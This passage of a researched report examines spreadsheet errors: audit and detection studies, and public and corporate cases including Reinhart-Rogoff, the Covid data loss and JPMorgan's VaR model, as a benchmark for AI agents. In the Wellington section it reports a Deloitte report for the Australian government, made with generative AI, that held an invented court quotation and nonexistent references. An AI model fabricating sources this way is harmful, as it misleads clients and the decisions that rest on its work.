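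It's hard to say how many of these errors were material. A 15% change in a figure that nobody uses won't alter a decision. Few builders thought an error had made their workbook useless. Some said the result was "close enough", and others already knew a formula wasn't quite right. The builders had an obvious reason to play the errors down, and Powell and colleagues did not check whether they were right.

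Quality also varied widely. All five workbooks from one small consulting firm were free of errors, while two workbooks at another organisation accounted for 66 of the 117 errors. Contrary to their expectations, the researchers saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. A workbook for scheduling a medical practice's staff was nearly perfect, though a mistake in it would have done little harm. A financial firm's workbooks for calculating billions of dollars in tax liabilities were hard to understand and prone to errors.

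The sample was small, and it may understate how often people make errors because the researchers asked for workbooks that the volunteers understood well. This kind of audit also misses mistakes in how someone framed the problem, and the researchers had no practical way to check most of the input data.

Panko thinks the first Dartmouth audit missed errors too. Its inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook, while the more intensive commercial audits took about a week of one person's time. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the inspectors received the files with nobody to explain them. The Dartmouth rates are probably minimums.

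### Where the 94% figure comes from

In August 2024, the science news site Phys.org published a press release headlined *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), reviewed 122 journal and conference papers on preventing and finding spreadsheet errors. It did not audit any spreadsheets. Its introduction gives the 94% figure for "faults" rather than critical errors, and cites two papers from 2007 and 2009 for it.

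The figure comes from a tally of audits by Panko, who also wrote the 2007 paper. He combined seven sources covering 88 spreadsheets, of which 94% contained errors. Two accounting firms, Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, had checked 45 of them and found errors in 91%. Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only those with major errors. Mercer Finance and Risk Consulting audited another 30, all project finance models, and raised issues with every one. The other 13 came from four small audits, one of which covered a single spreadsheet.

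In their review, Powell and colleagues object that three of the seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about what counted as an error. They especially criticize Panko's use of the Mercer audits. Mercer's auditors checked first versions, which the builders then revised six times on average. The auditors also reported "issues", and in the second Dartmouth audit fewer than a third of the issues turned out to be errors.

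Leaving out Mercer's models lowers the headline figure only slightly, from 94% to 91%. It has a much larger effect on another of Panko's averages, the cell error rate, which falls from 5.2% to about 1.3%. The lower rate is within the range that the Dartmouth researchers found.

Panko's choice of audits affects the 94% figure more. He left out older ones because he thought their methods were too weak to find most errors. In 2000, he calculated that audits had found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, or 91% of 54 if he counted only the audits from 1997 onwards. The older audits included 273 tax spreadsheets in which British officials had reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. He had good reason to doubt that 24% was the true rate, but the audits he kept were not a random sample either. Companies presumably pay accounting firms to check mainly large and complicated models, so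 the sample probably contains too many of them.

Two senior professional auditors gave Panko a much lower figure for the worst errors. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), both shared data with him in interviews suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. That is an estimate from two people rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a spreadsheet with an error may still be good enough to use.

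Auditors found errors, often serious ones, in most of the large business models they examined around the turn of the century. Their audits can't show what share of all business spreadsheets contains critical errors, and the 2024 headline added no new evidence.

### How many errors reviewers find

People are much worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. Researchers test detection by planting a known number of mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in a spreadsheet. Panko reports that participants found 60% of them on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people.

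In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, reviewers found 56% of the errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). Powell and colleagues, however, say that spreadsheet expertise did help in that experiment. In a second experiment, reviewers found about half of the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

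Detection rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the error. Anderson gave experienced spreadsheet developers a workbook with 14 seeded errors. Half had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14. Auditing software that Anderson tried caught only 27%. In Panko's work, reviewers found nearly 90% of typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas but did far worse with faulty logic and omissions. A reviewer may read a formula carefully and agree with it without thinking about what it leaves out.

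Having more people review a spreadsheet catches more errors. In a 1999 experiment, Panko had people go through a spreadsheet cell by cell, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each of three reviewers had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95%. The groups fell short of that, probably because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

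The groups did better only because they pooled what their members had already found alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) supports this. Its participants worked alone, but when the researchers combined the results of every possible set of three, the average set would have corrected 81% of the errors. Judging by these two experiments, a manager with three reviewers would do well to have each one check the whole workbook separately and then compare lists.

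Checking one's own work is less reliable. In webinar slides on reviewing spreadsheets, ICAEW (2024) says that people find 34% to 69% of errors this way and recommends a third-party review. People also find few errors while using a spreadsheet. Teo and Tan had participants change some inputs in spreadsheets they had built earlier. Only 13 out of 70 corrected any errors while doing this, and participants also introduced new ones.

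Most participants in these experiments had no training in finding errors, so a professional with a proper method and enough time may do better. Software teams that use such a method usually read about 100 lines of code per hour and stop after about an hour, because people miss more when they go faster or get tired. At 100 formulas per hour, a reviewer would need about 22 hours to check an average Mercer model, which had 2,182 different formulas.

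### What the human record means for the three views

The Dartmouth audits provide a rough benchmark for AI agents. About 1% to 2% of formula cells were wrong, and nearly half of the 25 workbooks in the second audit had an error that changed a figure. An agent that did better would improve on ordinary practice, though not on the consulting firm whose five workbooks had no errors.

However, error counts may not be a fair way to compare people with agents. Powell and colleagues suspect that many of the errors they found were harmless because builders watch the results that matter, fix the mistakes that affect them, and leave the rest. A non-expert can't do that with an agent's workbook. Even if an agent makes no more errors than a person, its errors could therefore lead to more bad decisions.

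Builders clearly need someone else to check their spreadsheets, because they are far too confident in their own work. But if one expert does no better than the average reviewer in these experiments, they will miss about four errors in ten, and a larger share of omissions. For a serious decision, the experiments suggest using at least two reviewers who work separately. Schnoor's comparison with airliners may fit here too, since airliners carry two pilots.

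Sarkar and his colleagues worry that people who hand over the work will stop questioning the result. The overconfidence experiment suggests that building a spreadsheet by hand doesn't make people question it much either. But the Dartmouth builders could recognize errors once shown them, which an agent's user may not be able to do. When the researchers pointed to a faulty formula, most builders quickly saw that it was wrong, and they very rarely needed an explanation of why or how to fix it.

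## Spreadsheet errors that reached public policy and public health

The audits of working spreadsheets measured how far an error moved a figure, but not how the wrong figure affected decisions. Four public cases make it possible to trace that effect. They show what kinds of mistakes got through and whether a qualified reviewer would have stopped them. They can't show how often bad spreadsheets mislead governments, because undetected errors go unreported. At least one of the four errors did less damage than its fame suggests.

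### An average that left out five countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper on whether heavily indebted countries grow more slowly. They sorted each year of data for 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups, by the country's public debt as a share of its GDP, or yearly output. Average growth was roughly 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% in the group above 90%.

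Politicians who wanted to reduce public debt soon took up the finding. In 2013 the US House of Representatives passed a budget plan by Republican Paul Ryan that cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, report that the British finance minister George Osborne and the European Commission's Olli Rehn also often cited the two economists' work.

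The summary sheet of the workbook had one row for each country and formulas that averaged the columns. For the period after 1946, the formulas should have covered rows 30 to 49 but stopped at row 44, which left out the last five countries on the list: Denmark, Canada, Belgium, Austria and Australia. The formulas for the data going back to 1790 had the same error, covering rows 5 to 19 instead of 5 to 24. Excel had no errors to flag because all the formulas were valid.

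The range error left out a quarter of the countries but had little effect on the −0.1% growth figure. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period. Australia and Canada did from 1946 to 1950, but those years were already missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's data. The error therefore removed only Belgium from the high-debt group, where it had spent 25 years and grown by 2.6% a year.

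The seven remaining countries had average growth rates in the workbook of 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for Ireland, 2.4% for the United Kingdom, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −2.0% for the United States and −7.9% for New Zealand. These rates average −0.1%, and putting Belgium back raises the average to 0.3%.

New Zealand affected the result far more than Belgium did. It had five years of debt above 90% of GDP, but the calculation used only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Someone miscopied this figure as −7.9% when moving it to the summary sheet. Over all five years, New Zealand's economy grew by an average of 2.6% a year. Because Reinhart and Rogoff averaged the countries' averages, New Zealand's one year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years.

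The published figure differed from a full calculation mainly because of the range error, the missing years, and the decision to give each country the same weight regardless of how many years it contributed. Herndon and colleagues calculated the result for every combination of these factors. Their preferred figure, 2.2%, uses all the available years and weights each year equally.

| Differences from the full calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
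|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Range error | 1.9% |
| Missing years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Range error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Range error and equal weight | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weight | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the miscopied figure | −0.1% |

The range error, the missing years and the weighting each lower the growth figure by 0.3 percentage points alone. The range error lowers it by 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on which of the others are present. The missing years and the weighting together lower it by 1.9 points, because the missing years leave New Zealand with a single terrible year and the weighting makes that year a large part of the result. Most of the gap between 2.2% and −0.1% therefore comes from choices about data and method, which no spreadsheet program could have flagged.

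Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range error at once. In their first statement, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking as *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called the error "sobering" but denied that it significantly affected their central message. About a week later, in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they rejected the other two charges. They pointed out that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when it had low debt and fast growth, and that including it would have strengthened their case.

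Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, added that they had excluded data they were still unsure about, and that equal weighting is normal in international finance because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating. He has a point about the weighting, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 years of British data are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. His critics accept that this could justify giving long episodes less weight. But here the method let one peculiar year in New Zealand dominate. The critics also complained that the paper included the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its economy was mostly shrinking, but left out the same years for three countries that were mostly growing.

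Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) published their own correction, *Errata*, which explains that they checked every cell and found a few blank ones that should have held numbers. Fixing the range error raised average growth at debt levels above 90% to 0.3%. Adding two of New Zealand's missing years raised it to 1.0%. Using a different historical source for New Zealand's growth raised it to 2.0%, nearly the same as their critics' figure, even though they kept their own weighting.

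The two sources give different dates for when New Zealand's wool boom turned to bust, and Reinhart and Rogoff said it wasn't obvious which was right. The choice of source changed the average by a percentage point, about three times as much as the range error did.

They had also said they preferred the *median*, the middle value, which one extreme year can't distort much. Their published median growth was 1.6% for the group with debt above 90% of GDP and 2.9% for the group just below. In the version of their correction that gives the high-debt group an average of 2.0%, its median rises to 2.5%, so the gap shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4.

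The error came to light through coursework at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Michael Ash and Robert Pollin asked everyone in their course to reproduce a published economics paper. Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, couldn't get the published results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Pollin at first assumed Herndon was wrong and took about a month to change his mind.

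Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online, but not the exact years and methods behind the paper. Herndon asked three times for these details. Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and he and his teachers published their critique 11 days later. For the previous three years, outsiders could see that the results were hard to reproduce but could not see the formula. Rogoff says that papers of this type did not have to come with data at the time, and that only a handful of the others in the same volume did.

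Anyone with the workbook and a basic knowledge of Excel could have found the range error by clicking on the average and counting the rows. Two eminent economists evidently had not. But a reviewer who checked only the formulas would have changed the average from −0.1% to 0.3% without affecting the paper's argument.

Getting from there to about 2% required someone to ask why a single year in New Zealand had so much influence. The outlier was easy to see, since six of the seven numbers lay between −2.0% and 2.9% and the seventh was −7.9%, but it took an economist to decide what to do about it.

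It is therefore wrong to say that a spreadsheet error caused austerity, the policy of cutting public spending and raising taxes to bring down debt. In *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (Pollin, 2014), Pollin agrees with Rogoff that there would have been nothing significant to discuss if the Excel error had been the only problem. He argues instead that Reinhart and Rogoff's findings as a whole gave austerity a good deal of support, whether or not they wanted that.

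Reinhart and Rogoff had argued for writing off some debts, and they cite work at the International Monetary Fund and elsewhere that also linked high debt to slower growth. Governments with large deficits had other reasons to cut spending, and nobody has shown that any of them would have acted differently if the paper had reported 0.3%.

The corrected data also still support part of the original finding. In the critics' calculation, countries with debt above 90% of GDP grew by 2.2% a year, compared with 3.2% in the group just below. Growth no longer collapses above 90%, and from 2000 to 2009 the most indebted group grew slightly faster than the group below it. A politician could still have used those numbers to argue for caution, but not to claim that growth stops at 90%.

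### A rail contract and the wrong year's pounds

In 2012 private companies bid to run long-distance trains on the West Coast Main Line, which connects London with Glasgow. In August the British government's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin Trains, the existing operator. FirstGroup had promised to pay the government more, with much of the money due late in the contract. A company that promises too much may run out of money and abandon the contract, so the department required each bidder's parent company to commit to lending its train operator money in a bad year, with larger loans required for riskier bids.

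Officials calculated the size of the loan with a spreadsheet model that the department had built for another purpose. The model estimated the revenue an operator would lose in a weak economy in *real* terms, meaning at the prices of one fixed year. But the loan had to be set in *nominal* terms, the pounds the operator would actually need at the time. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a loss of £100 million at today's prices becomes about £128 million in ten years. Officials treated the real figures as nominal ones, so the loans were too small.

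This would count as a wrong unit in the worked example's table of errors, but it is much harder to see than a discount rate of 1,000%. Every formula may be correct, and a loan that is too small by a quarter or a half still looks reasonable.

Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's board, led the official inquiry and found that the model was only part of the problem. The department had not given bidders enough information to work out how large a loan their bids would require. Officials then used their own judgement to set the amounts, departing from the guidance they had given bidders. Bidders could have complained about that even if the model had been correct.

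Virgin challenged the decision in court. While preparing the department's defence, officials rechecked the figures and found the mistakes, and on 3 October the government cancelled the award. It expected to reimburse the four bidders about £40 million for their bids. Without the lawsuit, the contract would probably have gone ahead with the wrong loan amount.

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, blamed weak senior oversight and poor checking both inside and outside the department. The department had hired outside legal and technical advisers for the competition, but no outside financial adviser. A qualified reviewer would very likely have caught the error in the model, because reviewers routinely check which year's prices a figure uses. In response, the British government later wrote rules for checking its own models.

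### Test results past the last row

In autumn 2020, Public Health England collected Covid-19 test results from commercial laboratories and passed them to contact tracers, who phoned people who had tested positive and told their contacts to stay at home. On the night of Friday 2 October, the agency discovered that its daily figures for the previous eight days had left out 15,841 cases, according to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). Most of these cases were from the last few days of that period.

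The laboratories had properly sent in their results as plain text lists. An automatic process at the agency copied these into Excel templates, which it then loaded into a central system. The BBC's *Covid: Test error 'should never have happened'* reports that the agency's developers had chosen XLS, an old Excel file type that holds only about 65,000 rows, while the current type holds more than a million. Each test took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left off any further cases.

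Every row in the finished file was correct, and the agency's dashboards correctly added up the cases they received. But towards the end of that week, the dashboards showed about 7,000 new cases a day when the true number was about 10,000.

The process had also worked until then. According to the BBC, the laboratories had not previously produced enough results to fill a template, and the agency was confident that it had not lost any results before. A reviewer who tested the process with August's data would have seen every case arrive. Only a test with more data than usual, or someone who knew the old format's limits, would have revealed the problem in advance.

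People who tested positive received their results on time and knew to isolate, but the delay affected their contacts. Tracers got the missing cases in the early hours of Saturday and had reached only about half of them by Monday afternoon. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that the incident had not substantially changed the government's view of the epidemic. The opposition said as many as 48,000 contacts might not have been isolating.

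Estimates of the harm differ enormously. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, the economists Fetzer and Graeber treated the error as a natural experiment, because chance had determined which cases reached contact tracers late. Infections and deaths later rose steeply in the areas the error had affected most. From this they estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths.

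That is about eight infections for every delayed case, and one death for every 11 delayed cases. These numbers are possible if each missed contact started a chain of infection that lasted for weeks. But the epidemic was growing at different speeds in different regions. If more cases were delayed in areas with fast-growing outbreaks, those areas would have had more infections later even with perfect contact tracing.

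Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, matched the missing records, 15,861 by their count, to the tracing system. They then compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same few days, looking at what happened to each group's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. The median time from test to tracing was six days in the delayed group and three days in the other.

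They expected the delay to do most harm at the second step, when contacts who didn't know they had been exposed went on to meet other people. At that step, about 5.8% of people in the delayed group caught the virus, compared with 5.7% in the comparison group. Outside the household, the figures were 7.9% in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group, but about four-fifths of the contacts at this step lived with the person who might have infected them. The shares admitted to hospital were similar, at 3.4% and 3.2%.

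The study provides much less evidence about deaths at this step. Three of the 21,201 people in the comparison group died within 28 days of a positive test. None of the 6,045 people in the delayed group did, but the same rate would produce fewer than one death in a group that size, so this is hardly evidence either way. The study also missed anyone whom a case forgot or declined to name, and the tracers reached only about half of those named.

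Several of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which took over this work from Public Health England and would presumably have preferred a reassuring answer. But the researchers knew which cases had gone missing. They say Fetzer and Graeber had to infer this from published totals and used slightly different dates.

Of the more than 34,000 people named as direct contacts of the delayed cases, ten died, so nearly all of the 1,500 deaths would have had to occur further along the chains of infection or among people nobody had named. The delay probably caused some additional infections outside the home, but 1,500 deaths looks much too high. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review of the research, judged the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. The only non-modelling study it found, a natural experiment on the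 failure of the tracing system, did not suggest an effect.

Comparing the number of positive results that the laboratories sent with the number that arrived in the central system would have caught the error. A person or a few lines of code could have done this. It requires no knowledge of Excel, so it is one of the few spreadsheet checks that a non-expert can do as well as an expert. But it has to run every day, because the file worked correctly until it filled up.

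The agency's first fix was to split the data into smaller batches, so that no template would reach its limit. Insiders told the BBC that they needed a more advanced system that didn't use Excel.

### Wellington's 330 surplus posts

In November 2025, Wellington City Council in New Zealand released a report on its staffing by the consulting firm Deloitte, which had charged NZ$435,000 for it. Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 more full-time posts than it needed. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) reports that Deloitte had counted some current employees a second time as vacant roles. Deloitte had also relied on three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower public spending.

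A paper for a council meeting in August 2026 listed further errors. Deloitte had costed every employee at a full-time salary, even those who worked part-time, which overstated the total staff cost by NZ$21.5 million. It had also assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job.

In the paper, the council called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number. That would make Deloitte's figure about 16% too high, though the council had not yet corrected for other assumptions that might be wrong. The council's figure still leaves a large surplus, so the known errors weaken the case for cuts but do not reverse it.

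The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker. In a radio interview on 1 September 2026, the mayor, Andrew Little, said that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI", but he did not say which parts or how he knew. When a reporter asked for more detail, his office pointed to the council paper. RNZ, citing that paper, reports numerical errors but nothing about AI. Six days after the interview, the PSA, the union that represents council staff, called it an "AI-penned report" in *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), as if this were settled.

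Deloitte has neither confirmed nor denied the mayor's claim. In a statement a week before the interview, a spokesperson said the firm uses AI tools "where appropriate" and that a human must sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions. The firm said it was satisfied that the report's conclusions reflected its work and professional judgement.

Even if the mayor is right about who wrote the text, that doesn't show whether a person or an AI system calculated the figures. The errors don't show this either, since a careless analyst or an agent could easily count the same job twice or forget that some people work part-time. RNZ also doesn't say whether Deloitte did the calculations in a spreadsheet.

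The evidence is stronger in an Australian case. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that didn't exist. The corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI. News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026), which discloses that it was written by an AI, compares the two cases and notes that nobody has found invented sources in the Wellington report.

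The effect of the errors is also unclear. On 7 September the council decided to abolish 141 roles in three departments and create 94, a net loss of 47 jobs. The union itself attributes the decision to the council's budget. The figure of 330 may have made cuts easier to defend, but no evidence shows that it determined which jobs were cut.

Deloitte's statement implies that a qualified person approved the figures, but that person may not have recalculated anything. A reviewer who compared the report's staff costs with what the council actually pays would have found a NZ$21.5 million gap. Explaining the gap and spotting the double-counted jobs would have required the council's records of hours and vacancies. An outside modeller with only Deloitte's workbook could have confirmed the arithmetic and still missed both errors.

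The council was better placed than anyone to check the report, and Deloitte seems to have asked it to. When the report came out, the union's national secretary, Duane Leo, complained that, according to the fine print, readers should validate the assumptions and not rely on them for decisions. The council's paper on the salary error came nine months later.

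## Spreadsheet errors at banks and companies that had controls

A large bank does far more checking than a council that receives a consultant's report. It employs specialists to examine its models before anyone relies on them, and risk managers to watch its traders. JPMorgan Chase had both in 2012, when it lost about $6 billion on trades whose risk it measured with a faulty spreadsheet.

The JPMorgan case is unusually well documented. A task force of the bank's managers published a 129-page report in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report that March, plus 600 pages of exhibits. Much less is known about three smaller failures, at Barclays, the power company TransAlta and Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Each organisation had strong reasons to be careful but missed a different kind of mistake.

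### JPMorgan's risk model

The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One of them, Bruno Iksil, traded so heavily that others in the market called him the London Whale.

JPMorgan limited its traders' risk partly by setting limits on *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95% level the bank used, losses should exceed VaR on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the CIO's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily while the CIO waited for a new VaR model that would show less risk.

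A mathematician in the London office had developed the new model. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before and had not received all the help he asked for. The model ran through a series of Excel workbooks, and staff copied data by hand from one and pasted it into the next, according to the task force's description quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

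One step measured how far the market's estimate of default risk had moved. The mathematician meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by the average of the two. The workbook divided it by their sum instead. Suppose the old rate, 2%, is in cell A2 and the new rate, 3%, is in B2:

| Method | Formula | Calculation | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the average | `=(B2-A2)/AVERAGE(A2:B2)` | 1 ÷ 2.5 | 40% |
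| Divide by the sum | `=(B2-A2)/SUM(A2:B2)` | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halves every calculated change. Someone who looked down the column would see nothing odd, because the changes would still be in the right proportion to each other. If default rates seem to move half as much as they do, a portfolio that depends on them looks much safer than it is.

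JPMorgan first reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter of 2012 was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The formula error may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different models. The CIO had wanted the new model because it thought the old one exaggerated the risk, and the new one might have given a much lower figure even with every formula right. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR but couldn't say by how much. It also couldn't establish when the error had entered the workbook, or whether it affected every instrument.

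### How the model won approval

Specialists in the bank's Model Review Group had to approve the new model, and they noticed its main practical weakness. They wrote that the calculation relied on manual work in spreadsheets and was "error prone". They approved it anyway at the end of January, with a plan for the CIO to automate the process. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for thinking that the CIO could do this in time. The CIO never automated the process, and neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk managers checked later whether it had.

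The reviewers also asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely. A *back-test* compares each day's actual loss with the VaR for that day, and requires no reading of formulas. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero, losses will exceed a VaR of half the proper size on about one day in five. That is about 12 days in 60 trading days, when there should be three. A fuller test might have exposed the faulty division, if it was already in the workbook.

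A week before the approval, the mathematician's manager, a trader, emailed him to "keep the pressure" on the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous online case study, says a deeper problem was that the reviewers considered whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to the CIO's role in proposing a new way to measure its own compliance. It adds that people have disputed whether the faulty division was deliberate. The task force treated it as an operational error.

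After the approval, the mathematician kept running the model himself, and staff often changed its formulas and code, so even a perfect review in January would soon have been out of date. The CIO's risk managers saw themselves as users of the model and felt little responsibility for how it worked. Some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and their new chief was still learning the job.

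The bank found the mistake only after the trades had gone badly wrong. In May it asked a member of the Model Review Group to recheck the software that performed the first step of the calculation. The reviewer found that the software did not use the approved method. This made little difference to VaR, but it led to a closer review of the rest of the model. JPMorgan stopped using the model and later found the faulty division. The bank's staff were evidently able to find the error, but did so only once they had a reason to be suspicious.

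### How much the model contributed to the loss

JP Morgan's report attributed part of its "London whale" loss to the spreadsheet error, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). In May 2012, when the known loss was still $2 billion, outside experts already disagreed about whether value at risk (VaR) had contributed to it, according to *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*.

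The timing supports the view that the new model made it easier for the CIO's traders to take on more risk. It lowered the office's measured risk just as they were adding to their positions. According to Senate investigators, the net size of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. With the old model, the traders would have had to keep asking for higher limits, and somebody might have refused.

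But VaR was only one of several alarms. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year. In February, another of the bank's risk measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the $6.2 billion it actually lost. A senior risk manager at the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". Managers had already raised one limit and let traders breach others, so they might well have done the same even if the VaR had been correct.

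The traders also hid some of the losses by overvaluing their positions, and JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. The CIO's managers halted the trading in late March. Most of the loss came afterwards, as prices moved against positions that were too large to sell quickly.

The model probably helped those positions grow, but it doesn't explain why the traders wanted them or why their managers disregarded so many other warnings. The changes that followed also went well beyond the spreadsheet. In January 2013, JPMorgan Chase told investors that it had accepted orders from two US regulators and that many of the required actions matched the recommendations of its own reviews.

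### Hidden contracts, shifted bids and a wrong month

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Barclays agreed to buy parts of it for $1.35 billion, excluding some of the more toxic assets (Stokdyk, 2008, *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts*). At 7:48pm on 18 September, Barclays sent its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, a workbook listing the contracts to include in the purchase. The workbook had nearly 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells, according to Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets*. The lawyers had to convert it to a PDF for the bankruptcy court's website by the end of the day.

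The workbook also contained 179 contracts that Barclays did not want. Somebody had hidden their rows, so Excel did not display them, but they were still in the file. According to the legal news site Above the Law, which drew on affidavits from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, a first-year lawyer reformatted the whole document without noticing that this made the hidden rows visible again. All 179 contracts went into the PDF and became part of the purchase agreement. Cleary Gottlieb then had to ask the court to exclude them, in a motion that mentioned the tight deadline, IT World Canada reported.

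Comparing the number of contracts displayed in the workbook Barclays sent with the number displayed in the PDF would have revealed the error. Reading either document carefully on its own would not have helped much. The workbook displayed the right contracts, and although the PDF displayed too many, a reader could not pick out the extras without already knowing which contracts Barclays wanted. The same kind of count would have caught the missing Covid-19 cases in England.

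In June 2003, the Canadian power company TransAlta told investors that "mismatched bids" in a spreadsheet had caused it to buy more contracts than it intended, at higher prices. The contracts protect against changes in the cost of sending electricity across New York's grid. TransAlta expected the mistake to cost US$24 million before tax (TransAlta, 2003).

In *TransAlta Corporation*, a commentary on the case, Pryor (2003) blames figures that somebody pasted into the spreadsheet, probably in the wrong rows. Suppose a company wants to bid $2 for contract A, $30 for B and $5 for C. If the prices slip down by one row, it bids $2 for B and $30 for C. It will probably lose B and pay six times what it meant to for C. Each price is still one the company intended to bid, and the column may still add up to the right total, so a reviewer would have to compare each price with the contract beside it to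 find the error.

TransAlta couldn't withdraw its bids, and Pryor says it noticed the error only when it learned that the bids had succeeded. She infers from the outcome that review and testing must have been inadequate. She is probably right, but the company said only that internal and external audits had found "an isolated clerical error", not whether a second person had looked at the bids. TransAlta was not new to the auction, having taken part since March 2002.

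Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests about $1.5 trillion, has to closely follow a *benchmark*, an official mix of shares and bonds. Ingram, in *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million*, quotes a Financial Times report that the fund lost 980 million kroner, about $92 million, because it had calculated the benchmark wrongly and held slightly too many US bonds. Starling Insights' *How Norges Handles Mistakes* (2024) describes the cause as an Excel mistake and says the story comes from a study of the fund's culture by the anthropologist Tone Danielsen.

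In that study, an employee identified only as "Simon" admits using 1 December instead of 1 November, although the right date was clearly marked. La Página's *El banco de Noruega perdió 86 millones de euros por un error* reports that nobody noticed for some months, until the year-end figures failed to match. The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, has described a "decimal error" of about 900 million kroner, which La Página takes to be the same incident. Simon's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

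The loss was about 0.006% of the fund, which would be very hard to spot in the fund's overall results. A benchmark from the wrong month presumably looked much like the correct one.

### Where the checks failed

All four organisations employed specialists and had procedures, but JPMorgan is the only one known to have had qualified people examine a model before anyone relied on it.

| Case | What went wrong | What failed in the checking |
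|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | A formula divided by a sum in place of an average | Reviewers approved the method without testing the workbook thoroughly, and traders were pressing them to finish |
| Barclays | Reformatting revealed 179 hidden rows | The workbook did not display the rows, and the PDF did not mark them as unwanted |
| TransAlta | Prices and contracts did not match | Probably nobody reviewed the bids effectively before the company submitted them |
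| Norway's fund | Somebody used the wrong month | No check caught the date when it was entered, and the year-end comparison came too late |

These cases are therefore weaker evidence against expert validation than they first appear. JPMorgan's reviewers did only part of the validation, because they focused on the model's logic as its designer described it. They knew the workbook was fragile, but they postponed the fix and did not follow up on it.

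The other three errors were in the data, not the formulas, so a financial modeller who audited the formulas could have missed them all. To find them, someone had to compare the workbook or its output with another source, such as the original list of contracts or the date in the instructions. That requires care and access to the right document, but little skill with Excel.

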